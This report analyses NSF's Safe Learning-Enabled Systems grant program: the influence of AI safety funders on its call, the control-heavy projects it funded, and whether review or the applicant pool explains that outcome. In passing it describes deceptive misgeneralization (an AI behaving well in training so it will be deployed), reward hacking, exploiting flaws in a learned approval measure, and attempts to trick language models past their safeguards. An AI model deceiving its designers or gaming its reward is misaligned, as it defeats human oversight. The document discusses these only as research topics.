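| Verification and rigorous evidence | A brief mention of certified robustness | Central for DARPA and for NSF's formal methods program | Mostly autonomy research |

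Where these passages appear in the call matters more than how many there are. The phrases from AI safety are mostly in the synopsis and introduction, where NSF explained why the subject was important. The phrases from autonomy research fill the list of what every proposal had to contain and the four special review criteria.

The LessWrong announcement, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, quotes three passages from the call, on reverse-engineering, monitoring for anomalies, and excluding work that only improves ordinary performance. It doesn't mention end-to-end properties or environmental assumptions, although a proposal without them had little chance. This selection hints at what the program's supporters cared about.

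### What applicants had to supply

Suppose a team wants to make a warehouse robot safe around people. Under NSF's rules, the team first has to state in precise, plain English what safety means for the whole robot, not just its camera or planning software. It might promise that the robot never moves faster than walking pace when a person is within two meters. It then lists the conditions under which the promise holds: people don't run, the lights stay on and the floor is dry.

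Next the team needs a way to establish how far the promise holds. It could use formal methods to work out every position the robot might reach under those assumptions and check that none breaks the rule. NSF also accepted rigorous empirical evidence. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the largest failure rate *p* compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs, the team needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The claim holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, so it depends heavily on the assumptions about the environment.

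Finally, the team has to use simulation, prototypes and trials on actual systems to show that the technique works. NSF allowed "sub-scale" systems, so a small laboratory robot would qualify.

This is close to the outline of an ordinary paper in robotics, control theory or formal methods, where researchers already state properties, list assumptions and test on machines. Researchers who study large language models would find it much more awkward. "The chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon" is easy to say, but its meaning depends on what counts as help, and the environment is anything a user might type. Interpretability researchers have a further difficulty, because discovering how one part of a model works doesn't establish an end-to-end property of the whole.

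These researchers could still qualify by choosing a narrow failure, measuring how often it occurs on a defined set of inputs and showing that their method reduces it. NSF asked for the *degree* to which a property holds and did not require proof. It also counted "foundational" systems, which others later apply in many domains, as learning-enabled, and this category seems to cover large language models. When NSF announced the first awards in October 2023, it said the program included generative AI, a term it had not used when describing the call's scope.

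Some of the people Open Philanthropy tended to fund could therefore have applied. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million in grants that followed the 2021 request. The recipients included interpretability researchers at Northeastern, Princeton and Stanford, which were all eligible for SLES. These researchers would have had to recast their work as a safety plan for a whole system, and some may have decided that doing so in a fifteen-page proposal wasn't worth the effort.

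NSF returned proposals for Synergy projects, the larger class of grant, without review if their plans did not include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. This rule seems to continue an earlier NSF practice, since the 2021 cyber-physical call had required medium-sized and large projects to demonstrate their theories in a prototype or testbed. The rule is easier for language-model researchers to meet than for roboticists, because a language model is itself an actual system that anyone can download and experiment on, while a roboticist has to buy or build a machine.

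The rule was a barrier for theorists and for people who study dangers they expect only from future systems. One of the failures in Open Philanthropy's request was "deceptive misgeneralization", in which an AI system behaves well during training so that people will deploy it, and then pursues other aims. In 2023 a researcher could have built a toy version of this, but would have struggled to argue that it was a safety-critical system with a measurable end-to-end guarantee. The researcher could still apply for a smaller Foundation grant, where the automatic rejection did not apply, but the general requirements also called for validation on actual systems.

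Open Philanthropy had set very different requirements in 2021. It asked for only two to five pages and let anyone apply, but applicants had to explain how their results would help avoid the failures it feared or reduce the chance that power-seeking AI deprives humanity of its influence. It promised to examine these answers critically. An engineer with an excellent plan for safer drones could have completed NSF's four sections easily but struggled to give Open Philanthropy this explanation. This difference in requirements is better evidence against heavy donor control than any difference in vocabulary, because it affects who applies.

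### What NSF kept out

NSF ruled out four kinds of proposal. Two were, as one would expect, projects that apply existing machine-learning methods without considering safety and projects on learning-enabled systems that don't also focus on safety. These exclusions offer only limited protection against absorption, since an applicant with a decent safety plan would already avoid both.

NSF also excluded research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries, which is odd because both traditions included it. Hendrycks and colleagues made resistance to attack half of their robustness problem, and Neema described DARPA's goal as guaranteeing safety "in adversarial environments". NSF may have wanted to avoid funding the same subject twice, because it already ran a large security program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace.

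A funder who wanted to support neglected research might have been happy to leave out adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues rated it the least neglected of their twelve topics because so many people already worked on it. Open Philanthropy's interest in the subject is clearer in 2025, when it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research and listed adversarial machine learning first among five categories.

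NSF did not define "adversary," so the exclusion could be read as covering AI systems as well as the human attackers NSF presumably meant. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that an AI system trained to score well on a learned measure of human approval has an incentive to find and exploit errors in that measure, much as an attacker would. Open Philanthropy wrote that a deceptive system would have an "adversarial relationship" with its designers. A cautious applicant might therefore have dropped a proposal about deceptive AI, or avoided describing it in those terms.

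The last exclusion caused an argument on LessWrong. NSF would not fund proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a team could not argue that a more accurate image classifier makes cars safer. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* interpreted this as ruling out research with "high capabilities externalities". These are side effects of safety research that make AI systems more powerful, and people who think powerful AI is dangerous want to keep them small.

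A commenter replied that the rule was much narrower, and that NSF had excluded only work that creates safety by removing incompetence, as standard measures define it. The commenter thought the rule did not clearly exclude work that improves a model's understanding of its own situation, or tools for understanding models, even if those tools turn out to be more useful for making models powerful than for making them safe.

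The commenter was right about the text. NSF's test is about how a project improves safety, so a project with a sound safety plan would pass even if it also made AI systems far more capable. NSF also invited methods for "improving the performance" of systems by directly changing their internal logic, which would be odd if it aimed to avoid advancing capabilities.

Still, the exclusion probably owes something to AI safety researchers. It follows from the claim that safety requires more than accuracy, which NSF had made in words close to those of Hendrycks and colleagues. NSF's 2014 cyber-physical call, by contrast, listed capability and safety together among the benefits it hoped for and did not suggest that research on one might hinder the other. If the donors' side did want a rule against advancing capabilities, the exclusion was a weak version of it.

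### Who might have written it

The wording shows that AI safety writing influenced how NSF introduced the program, but not who brought that writing to NSF. Hendrycks or a colleague at the Center for AI Safety might have supplied a draft during the year of negotiation. An Open Philanthropy employee might have passed on the paper. Or an NSF program officer looking for a good summary of the field might have found a well-known one and borrowed from it. The Center's statement that it advised on the program makes the first possibility somewhat more likely.

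The donors' concerns may have shaped the call even though it never mentions catastrophe. Hendrycks explained in comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that he and his coauthors had kept existential risks implicit in their paper "to prevent needless dismissiveness". He would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could help against engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI. A phrase like "monitoring for anomalous behavior" can therefore suggest a catastrophe or a faulty drone, depending on the reader. Someone who wanted NSF to support research on extreme risks might have chosen this neutral language, but so might an official who had never thought about those risks.

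The requirements are more informative because they determined who could compete. They come from a tradition that NSF and DARPA built before the philanthropies were involved, and they suit researchers in that tradition. Most likely, people close to the donors helped persuade NSF that the subject mattered and supplied some of the language for saying so, while NSF staff wrote the requirements in terms they already trusted.

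Only drafts or letters could show whether the donors asked for more and NSF refused. An early draft with a section on human feedback or deceptive AI would suggest that NSF had resisted. If the first draft already contained the end-to-end requirements, the donors probably never tried to change them. The philanthropies don't have to publish their correspondence, but NSF is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a request for its 2022 exchanges with outside advisers might answer the question.

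## What the panels funded

NSF announced the first SLES awards in October 2023. Eleven projects shared $10.9 million, and most of them aim to keep vehicles, robots or power systems safe. The projects traceable to the second round, in 2024, are similar. Both rounds included almost no interpretability research, which Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2021 and Good Ventures was paying academics to do.

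### The first round

This section sorts the projects by the system whose safety the researchers want to establish, and a different sorting would change the counts. *Control* covers systems that act over time, such as vehicles, robots and power grids, as well as software agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Generative AI* covers models that produce text or other content, along with language models generally. Everything else goes under *other machine learning*. The aims described below come from the summaries NSF published with the awards.

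| Institutions | Aim | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | A supervisor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when necessary | Control |
| Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Power systems that cope with rare or unexpected events | Control |
| Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Safety guarantees for distributional reinforcement learning | Control |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with mathematical and empirical guarantees | Control |
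| Illinois; South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles | Control |
| Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley | A link between safety monitoring during use and design beforehand | Control |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios | Control |
| Nebraska–Lincoln; Augusta | Yes-or-no and numerical safety assessments of autonomous systems | Control |
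| Harvard | Theoretical assurances, checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Generative AI |
| UCLA; Illinois | Safety constraints on AI programs that generate sequences | Generative AI |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detection of data unlike the data a model learned from | Other machine learning |

Eight projects were on control, two were on generative AI, and one was on neither. The count is by project rather than by dollar amount because NSF reported only the total funding.

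Longer descriptions of four of the eight control projects suggest that they are not primarily studies of neural networks that happen to use a robot. The summaries, at a sentence or two each, are too short to rule that out.

*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), written for the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, describes two awards to the university. One team plans to teach a robot to cook pasta and set a table. The researchers write the task as a logical specification of what the robot must do and avoid, then use pictures to link the words to real objects and events, so that the robot can tell whether water is boiling or has spilled. The robot monitors itself for mistakes as it works. The team also deliberately builds kitchens in which the robot is likely to fail, since a failure in the laboratory does less harm than one in somebody's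 home.

The other Pennsylvania project, with Berkeley, will use a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario. Before deployment, the researchers train it on problems they can predict, by varying its surroundings and looking for the worst cases. After deployment, the robot must detect situations outside its training, stay reasonably safe and collect data for the next design. Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, told Mallon that a robot learns little about safety from walking on flat ground but a lot from one slip on a patch of oil. He wants a theory for measuring how much each kind of data is worth.

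"I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said, provided the robot eventually succeeds. His plan is sensible for a machine that can break without hurting anyone, but the project is far from the concerns under which Open Philanthropy filed its grant. People who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI could not accept a similar plan, because they expect some failures to be impossible to recover from.

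The Illinois and South Carolina project uses two kinds of controller, according to Tucker's account for the University of Illinois. A learned controller performs well but is hard to guarantee, so the system switches between it and a more conservative one that engineers can vouch for. The team hoped to test this on electric cars and small drones by the third year. Its leader, Naira Hovakimyan, also works on learning systems for uncrewed aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration could certify.

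Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives a full abstract for the Nebraska and Augusta award. The researchers are developing a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when, such as that a car must never come within a meter of a cyclist. Their version also handles probability, so an engineer could check both whether the car satisfies the rule and how likely it is to do so. The team will test its tools on small but real autonomous vehicles.

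The Michigan project, on distributional reinforcement learning, is further from hardware. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average result of an action, while the distributional kind estimates the whole range of results and their probabilities. Suppose one policy always causes damage of 1, while another causes none in 99 cases out of 100 and damage of 100 in the remaining case. Their averages are equal, but an engineer who can see the full distribution can reject the second policy by requiring, for example, that the chance of damage above 10 stay below one in a thousand. Alignment researchers also study reinforcement learning agents, so classifying the project under control is partly a convention, though control would still have seven of the eleven without it.

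Wisconsin's project is the hardest of the first round to classify. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) opens with a model trained on road scenes that labels an unfamiliar object a billboard, with 95 percent confidence, and judges it safe to keep driving. The paper then turns to language models that also process images. The project falls outside the two main groups because out-of-distribution detection could help both kinds of system. It is also very close to anomaly detection, which Hendrycks and his coauthors had rated highly.

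The two projects on generative AI are closer to the philanthropies' concerns. The title of Harvard's project refers to generative AI safety in the "Near and Long Term", and its researchers want assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. NSF's summary of the UCLA project mentions aligning AI with human values, along with preventing discrimination and building public trust. Either might well have interested a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. But neither NSF's eleven summaries nor the longer descriptions of the four control projects mention interpretability, though it could still be a small part of one of the other projects.

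### The second round

The 2024 awards are harder to identify and count. NSF gives each institution in a collaborative project its own award number, so a count of award numbers includes some projects twice. Collaborative titles begin with "Collaborative Research: SLES:", so a search for titles that begin with "SLES:" would miss them.

The most useful single record is the agenda in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, which lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators at a February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania. Eleven of the talks were about ten of the 2023 projects, because Nebraska and Augusta each sent a speaker for their joint project. The other ten match no 2023 title and were most likely about projects from the second round.

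Some of these ten are better documented than others. Award records on CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers on cyber-physical systems, confirm the Purdue project and Georgia Tech's part of its collaboration with Cornell, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. Utah's award and one of the two at Illinois are also dated 2024. The Southern California talk and the other Illinois talk name the program but give no award year. The agenda is the only source for the remaining four, and Berkeley's talk could be a report on one of the two 2023 projects that Berkeley took part in.

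| Institutions | Aim | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell; Georgia Tech | A combination of two kinds of reinforcement learning that stays safe in extreme events | Control |
| Purdue | Testing, debugging and repair of self-driving software in near-collisions | Control |
| Southern California | Safe networks of drones, vehicles or robots | Control |
| New Hampshire | Assistive robots for older people that learn safe behavior from demonstrations | Control |
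| UC Berkeley (possibly a 2023 award) | Learned certificates that a system is safe | Control |
| Utah | Guarantees for systems that learn their goals from people | Control, borderline |
| Oregon State | Agents whose norms agree with those of people | Control, borderline |
| Illinois | Locating and editing safety information in language models | Generative AI |
| Illinois | Safe neural networks for data about connections | Other machine learning |
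| Ohio State | Long-term safety where people and algorithms adapt to each other | Other machine learning |

The list is probably close to complete. NSF had planned about nine awards per deadline, and this list has nine or ten. The workshop agenda had a talk for every 2023 project except Princeton's, so if it covered the second round equally well, about one project is missing. The missing project may have been in the poster session, but people without SLES awards presented posters too. Xi Peng of the University of Delaware, for example, had a poster on self-driving vehicles that the agenda doesn't link to an award.

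On this count, seven of the ten 2024 projects are about control, one is about generative AI and two are about neither.

The Cornell and Georgia Tech project, a typical control project, combines two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses the predictions to choose actions, while a model-free system learns directly which actions bring good results. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who received $400,000 for Georgia Tech's part, said in Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that his team would use the learned model to predict how a safe policy will behave and then adjust the actions. The university's example is a drone that keeps its course in strong wind and avoids telephone poles. In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*,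 Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) planned experiments with robotic cars in a miniature city and with a virtual-reality driving simulator.

The project's abstract, as reproduced in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, starts with learning-enabled systems "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities". It then repeats the complaint about "pointwise" testing and "static coverage". The SLES call shares these phrases with Hendrycks and his coauthors. So language from a paper by AI safety researchers passed into a federal call, and then into the abstract of a control theory project on robotic cars.

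The researchers used the vocabulary of AI safety to describe work that would fit in any control theory program, which is a small, clear example of what the absorption reading predicts. Applicants often repeat a funder's words, and doing so doesn't make the research worse. But it means the wording of award abstracts is poor evidence of what the donors achieved, because a search for AI safety phrases would overstate the donors' influence on the projects.

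The Southern California project, *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025), addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. People who worry about advanced AI often discuss this problem. Lindemann's systems are groups of machines that fight wildfires, search for survivors after earthquakes or move goods around warehouses. Lindemann proposes deriving the reward from a formal specification of the task, such as a rule that the drones must avoid strong gusts.

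Utah's project has the best claim to be alignment research. Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, put the heading "The Alignment Problem" on several slides and asked how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. Specifying a goal by hand is hard, so the system infers a reward function from human feedback, which may be messy. Brown wants to bound the damage from a wrong inference. A guarantee of this kind typically has the form

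P(V* − V ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V* is the value of the best possible behavior by the person's true standards, V is the value of what the system does, and ε and δ are small numbers. In words, the system is very likely to do almost as well as it could have done if it had known exactly what the person wanted. Brown also proposes "unit tests" for alignment, by analogy with the short checks programmers run on pieces of code.

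Learning from human feedback was one of the four areas in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* describes Brown's whole research program as work on a challenge in "AI alignment and safety". This report classifies the project as control because Brown's systems are mostly robots and other agents that act, but someone sorting by purpose would put it in a different category. The award was small by SLES standards, at $439,425 according to Brown's list of grants.

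The title of the Oregon State talk, "No Bad Surprises: Aligning Agent and Human Norms via Specification Refinements", also uses the language of alignment. Its method, refining the specification of an agent's task, is familiar in formal methods too, so the title alone doesn't show which field the talk belongs to.

One Illinois project comes closest to interpretability. In *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, Zhao (2025) compares a language model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, before and after further training on a task. If θ is the parameters before training and θ′ the parameters after, the difference τ = θ′ − θ contains everything the model learned from the task. Zhao then looks for a mask γ, a list of zeros and ones, such that θ + γ⊙τ still performs the task well. (⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero in the mask cancels a change and a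 one keeps it.) In experiments on standard language tasks, masks that kept roughly 1 to 10 percent of the changes were enough, and the positions of the ones show where in the model the relevant information sits.

Zhao's group applied this method to safety training in multilingual models. The slides list interpretability, with a question mark, as a possible benefit of such masks. The doubt seems justified, because finding where a model stores something doesn't explain what the model computes there, which is mainly what interpretability researchers want to know. SLES therefore funded at most one interpretability project in two rounds, and none under a strict definition.

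The last two projects have little to do with robots or chatbots. A second Illinois team received $800,000, the maximum for a Foundation grant, to study graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as payments between bank accounts. Hanghang Tong, one of the team's leaders, gave fraud detection as an example in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024). Transaction records contain errors, and fraudsters change their behavior to avoid the detector. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defines safety as assured performance despite such hazards. Many people would call this reliability, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary good engineering of a fraud detector.

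Ohio State's project is about people who respond to algorithms. *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2025) gives the example of applicants who altered their data to qualify for a welfare program. If the system learns from the altered data, its later decisions change, and people respond to those as well. Harm can build up over many rounds even when each decision looks acceptable. Some people who worry about advanced AI are interested in this kind of gradual harm, but Open Philanthropy hadn't asked academics to study it in 2021.

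The two rounds total 21 projects, of which fifteen are about control, three about generative AI and three about neither. Control has a majority however one treats the doubtful cases. If Utah and Oregon State are not counted as control, it has thirteen of 21. If Berkeley is also left out, in case it was a report on a 2023 award, control has twelve of twenty.

### Beside the philanthropies' own grants

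Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals shows fairly directly what it wanted from academics. Of the 21 SLES projects, Utah's fits the request best, although the request was about large neural networks and Utah's Brown works largely with robots. Zhao's project might fit under interpretability. A lenient reader could add the Harvard, UCLA and Oregon State projects, for a total of five. The other 16 do not clearly fit any of the request's four areas.

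The awards fit the roadmap by Hendrycks and his coauthors much better than they fit Open Philanthropy's 2021 request. The roadmap's first two problems were robustness to unusual events and monitoring for hazards, and at least ten of the 21 projects are about one or both. They include Wisconsin's detector, Princeton's supervisor, Virginia's crash scenarios and the fraud detectors at Illinois. Control engineers had worked on unusual events for decades before the roadmap, so the match doesn't show that it influenced the projects. Still, somebody from the Center for AI Safety who had advised NSF could be reasonably satisfied with the awards, while an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who compared them with the 2021 request might be disappointed.

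The grants that followed the 2021 request confirm the difference. Under the rule used for SLES, the interpretability projects at Northeastern, Princeton and Stanford would be classified as generative AI or other machine learning, depending on the network they study. None of them appears to be a control project.

These grants show a difference in kind, but there are too few of them to measure it. Open Philanthropy recommended other grants to US academics between 2022 and 2024, and any percentage compared with SLES's fifteen out of 21 would have to include them. Some of the contrast also follows from the terms of the request, because a donor that asks only for work on deep learning will get little on power grids, regardless of its grantmakers' views on the subject.

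Every SLES award on the two lists went to a university or a university's research arm, although independent nonprofits could apply. The philanthropies were already funding organizations outside academia. In a single year, Good Ventures paid the Center for AI Safety nearly as much as NSF gave all eleven teams in the first round. Through SLES, the philanthropies' money reached people those organizations did not employ.

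Later grants show that the two funders could interpret the same broad subject differently. In October 2025, UMIACS's *Zhang Receives Award from Open Philanthropy to Enhance Safety in Generative-AI Agents* (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy had funded Kaiqing Zhang, an electrical engineer at the University of Maryland, to study how language models interact with one another. Lindemann's SLES project is also about what goes wrong when learning systems share an environment, but its agents are mostly machines that move. Timing may explain some of the difference, because agents built on language models were much more common by the time of the Maryland award, a year after the second SLES round.

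### Whether the same people won both

There is little sign that the same researchers won both direct grants and SLES awards, which would have made the small overlap of topics matter less. Of the universities named above as recipients of direct grants after the 2021 request, only Princeton also had an SLES award. Its direct grant funded interpretability research and its SLES award funded a safety supervisor for robots, so the two could share an investigator but probably did not. This comparison leaves out Open Philanthropy's other academic grantees in those years. It could also easily miss co-investigators who never spoke at the workshop, since each SLES team had several members.

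Ohio State is another case where SLES awards and Open Philanthropy's separate grants nearly overlapped. Its researchers took part in one SLES project in 2023 and apparently won another in 2024. In September 2025, the university's data analytics institute (TDAI 2025) announced that Open Philanthropy had given two AI safety grants to Huan Sun, a computer scientist at the university. Xueru Zhang, who gave the SLES talk on people and algorithms, belongs to the same department. So by 2025 both sources of money were reaching one department through different people, and colleagues can influence each other without sharing a grant.

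Sharon Li, who leads the Wisconsin project, has a tie to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy with its own program in AI safety science. Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* lists her as a participant. At least one private AI safety funder besides Open Philanthropy was evidently interested in an SLES investigator, and hers was the 2023 project that fit least neatly with the control engineers.

### What the investigators said about themselves

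About eighty people attended the February 2025 workshop, which was organized by Rajeev Alur, the leader of Pennsylvania's kitchen-robot project. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) later reported that most SLES investigators "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods." The paper gives no numbers, but Alur works in formal methods and would know the people, and the statement agrees with the count of projects. The awards went to control projects, and because most of the investigators had trained in control or neighboring fields, they probably had not moved into control because of the program.

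Alur and the other organizers thought this was too narrow. They invited machine-learning theorists, who look for guarantees at the design stage, and language researchers who try to make large models more factual and logical. The ASSET Center, which hosted the meeting, had announced that the discussion would cover safety as the machine-learning community studies it, in order "to broaden the scope of SLES."

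The guest list includes university researchers, NSF staff and a few people from NASA, IBM and Galois, a software research company. It lists nobody as a representative of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or the Center for AI Safety, and nobody from the companies that build the most capable AI models. The donors may have attended unlisted, since this was the main gathering of the people they had helped to fund. They could also have followed the program through the researchers' reports, because NSF had agreed to share information from them.

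Alur and colleagues also gave a narrower account of the program's purpose than NSF had given. In the call, NSF said that safety requires more than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability", referring to AI systems in general. In the workshop report, Alur and colleagues used almost the same sentence but limited it to the "safety of autonomous systems". They then said that this need motivated NSF to start SLES, and in their summary they called autonomous systems for control and robotics the "catalyst" for the program.

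This is doubtful as history. The Center for AI Safety, which said it had helped initiate the program, was never mainly interested in robots. NSF had also said in 2023 that SLES covered generative AI, and it funded two projects on it. The added words are better evidence of how participants saw the program two years later. Most of them built safe machines, and they read the opening passage of the call as a description of their own field, whatever the donors had hoped it would convey.

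The working group on definitions gave concrete examples of safety, such as a car that never exceeds the speed limit and a drone that never hits the ceiling. It also discussed "catastrophic failures" and harm to society as a whole, giving the example of a fleet of self-driving vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice because they share the same faulty AI. The possibility that an AI system might pursue its own aims against its designers does not come up in the report, although it was the main worry behind Open Philanthropy's request.

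The workshop nevertheless covered some subjects that SLES had left out. NSF had excluded research on adversaries from the call, but one of the workshop's four working groups discussed attacks and defenses, including attempts to trick language models into ignoring their safeguards. The workshop report also cites work from the donors' side of the field, including a benchmark for such attacks that Hendrycks helped write and a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" whose coauthors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists who warn about advanced AI.

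Alur and colleagues also recommended more interpretability research on language models, and described how researchers might identify the "circuits" that become active when a model is about to produce something harmful. They thought both defenders and attackers could use this knowledge, and warned that some existing studies were limited to toy examples. Open Philanthropy had asked academics to work on interpretability in 2021, but the SLES investigators still listed it as future work after NSF had made both rounds of awards.

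## Whether review or the pool of applicants made the difference

Control projects won most of the SLES awards, perhaps because NSF received more proposals for them rather than because academic reviewers preferred them to the research Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2021. If, for example, NSF received forty proposals about robots and two about interpretability, a panel with no preference would probably have funded much the same projects.

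Which projects received awards depended on the call's rules, researchers' decisions about whether to apply, the panels' ratings and the program officers' choices. Any one of these could alone have produced the control majority.

| Filter | How it could favor control | Evidence that would isolate it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call's rules | The requirements suit people who build and test machines | Proposals that NSF returned without review, and accounts from researchers who read the call and gave up | Only the call itself |
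| The decision to apply | Control researchers apply in larger numbers | A count of all proposals by subject | No |
| The panels' ratings | Reviewers rate a control proposal above an equally good one on another subject | Ratings of funded and rejected proposals, with a separate judgment of their quality | No |
| The program officers' choices | Officers invite mostly control specialists, or pass over well-rated proposals on other subjects | The list of reviewers, and the ratings beside the final decisions | No |

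Outsiders could learn a good deal about who applied by surveying the US academics who held Open Philanthropy grants in 2023. The survey would show how many read the call, how many applied and why the others didn't. Rejected applicants also have verbatim copies of their own reviews and could publish them.

Open Philanthropy is even better placed to know whether the panels turned down strong interpretability work, because it had access to the proposals and reviews. Its staff may already have the answer, but they do not seem to have shared it publicly.

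### What is known about the applicants

NSF does not appear to have published the number of SLES proposals or their success rate. Littman's remark to Federal News Network about "fantastic proposals" is the nearest thing to an official comment on the pool, and he didn't say how many there were or what they were about.

General success rates allow a rough estimate of how many proposals SLES received in its first round. NSF funded 26 percent of proposals across the whole agency in fiscal year 2021, according to its *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023). *AI Grant Success Rates by Agency*, a guide for applicants from the commercial website Granted AI, gives fiscal year 2024 rates of 22 percent for the computer science directorate and 15 percent (317 of 2,122 proposals) for its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which covers machine learning and robotics. If the SLES rate fell between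 15 and 26 percent, its eleven first-round awards would imply between 42 and 73 proposals. The rate for a one-off competition with unusual requirements could easily fall outside that range.

The call's terms give some hints about who applied. The first deadline came 88 days after NSF posted the call, which favored people who already had a suitable project under way. NSF set no limit on the number of proposals from one institution, so a university with many roboticists could submit several. Mallon reported that the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory had a winner in each size class in the first round. Robotics laboratories evidently took the call seriously, though we can't tell from two wins how many others applied and lost.

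### What chance alone could do

Suppose that all the applicants were equally good, that a share *p* of them worked on control and robotics, and that NSF picked eleven winners at random. The probability of eight or more control projects is then

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 8, 9, 10 and 11.

If half the applicants worked on control, this probability is 232/2,048, or about 11 percent. If 40 percent did, it falls to about 3 percent. The same method works for both rounds together, in which 15 of the 21 projects were on control. All the shares in the table are hypothetical.

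| Hypothetical share of applicants in control | Chance of 8 or more out of 11 | Chance of 15 or more out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 70% | 57% | 55% |

If 40 percent of the applications were about control, most people would start to suspect that something in the process favored it, but if the share were 60 or 70 percent, there would be nothing to explain. The award list therefore can't show whether review made the difference unless the makeup of the applicant pool is also known.

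The figures for both rounds are less decisive than they look. If Utah's and Oregon State's projects don't count as control, the total drops to 13 of 21, and the 4 percent in the second row becomes 19 percent. The rounds also weren't independent. NSF announced the first winners in October 2023, about three months before the second deadline, so researchers could see what had won before deciding whether to apply.

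The strength of the preference needed to explain the awards depends on the share of applicants who worked on control. In the first round, eight winning projects were on control and three were not. If there had been 50 applicants and 20 had worked on control, their success rate would have been 40 percent, four times the 10 percent rate for everybody else. If 36 of the 50 had worked on control, the rates would have been nearly equal, at 22 and 21 percent.

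Even a fourfold advantage wouldn't prove that reviewers were biased, because the assumption that the proposals were equally good may be wrong. The four required sections suited the way control engineers already work, so these engineers may have written better answers to NSF's questions. In that case, a fair panel would also have favored them, and the advantage would have come from the program's rules.

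### What experiments on grant review suggest

Researchers who run their own grant competition know exactly which proposals the reviewers had to choose from. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran one at a US medical school for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, calling for ideas on endocrine-related disease. They received 150 proposals of about six pages each and recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers to score them from 1 to 10. Some evaluators specialized in the disease and others had never published on it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

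Evaluators whose own publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. This is a large effect, since the standard deviation of scores was only 1.7 after accounting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists score lower because they notice more flaws. They looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests and found none.

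If SLES reviewers behaved the same way, a panel of control engineers would have been harder on control proposals than on interpretability proposals. The control majority would then have occurred despite the reviewers' expertise, which would make the rules and the applicant pool more plausible explanations.

However, Li studied committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and found that proposals citing committee members were more likely to win grants, as Boudreau and colleagues report. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together. SLES reviewers had to judge the applicants' qualifications, so they must have known who they were, and NSF allowed for panel discussion too. In both respects SLES was closer to Li's committees than to the blinded experiment, so it's unclear whether a control engineer on an SLES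 panel would have been harder or easier on colleagues.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators marked down very novel proposals. They measured novelty by counting pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In their main estimate, scores fell by about 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal, but the most novel fifth accounted for the decline. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. The evidence for this is weaker than for the result on expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random, and very unusual ideas may be less likely to work.

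In 2023, a proposal to derive an end-to-end safety guarantee from the internals of a language model would have combined ideas in an unusual way. Applying a familiar control method to a neural network was new but not strange, and the experiment suggests that evaluators like this kind of novelty. Outside medicine, *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) cites similar evidence that interdisciplinary proposals to the Australian Research Council succeeded less often than others.

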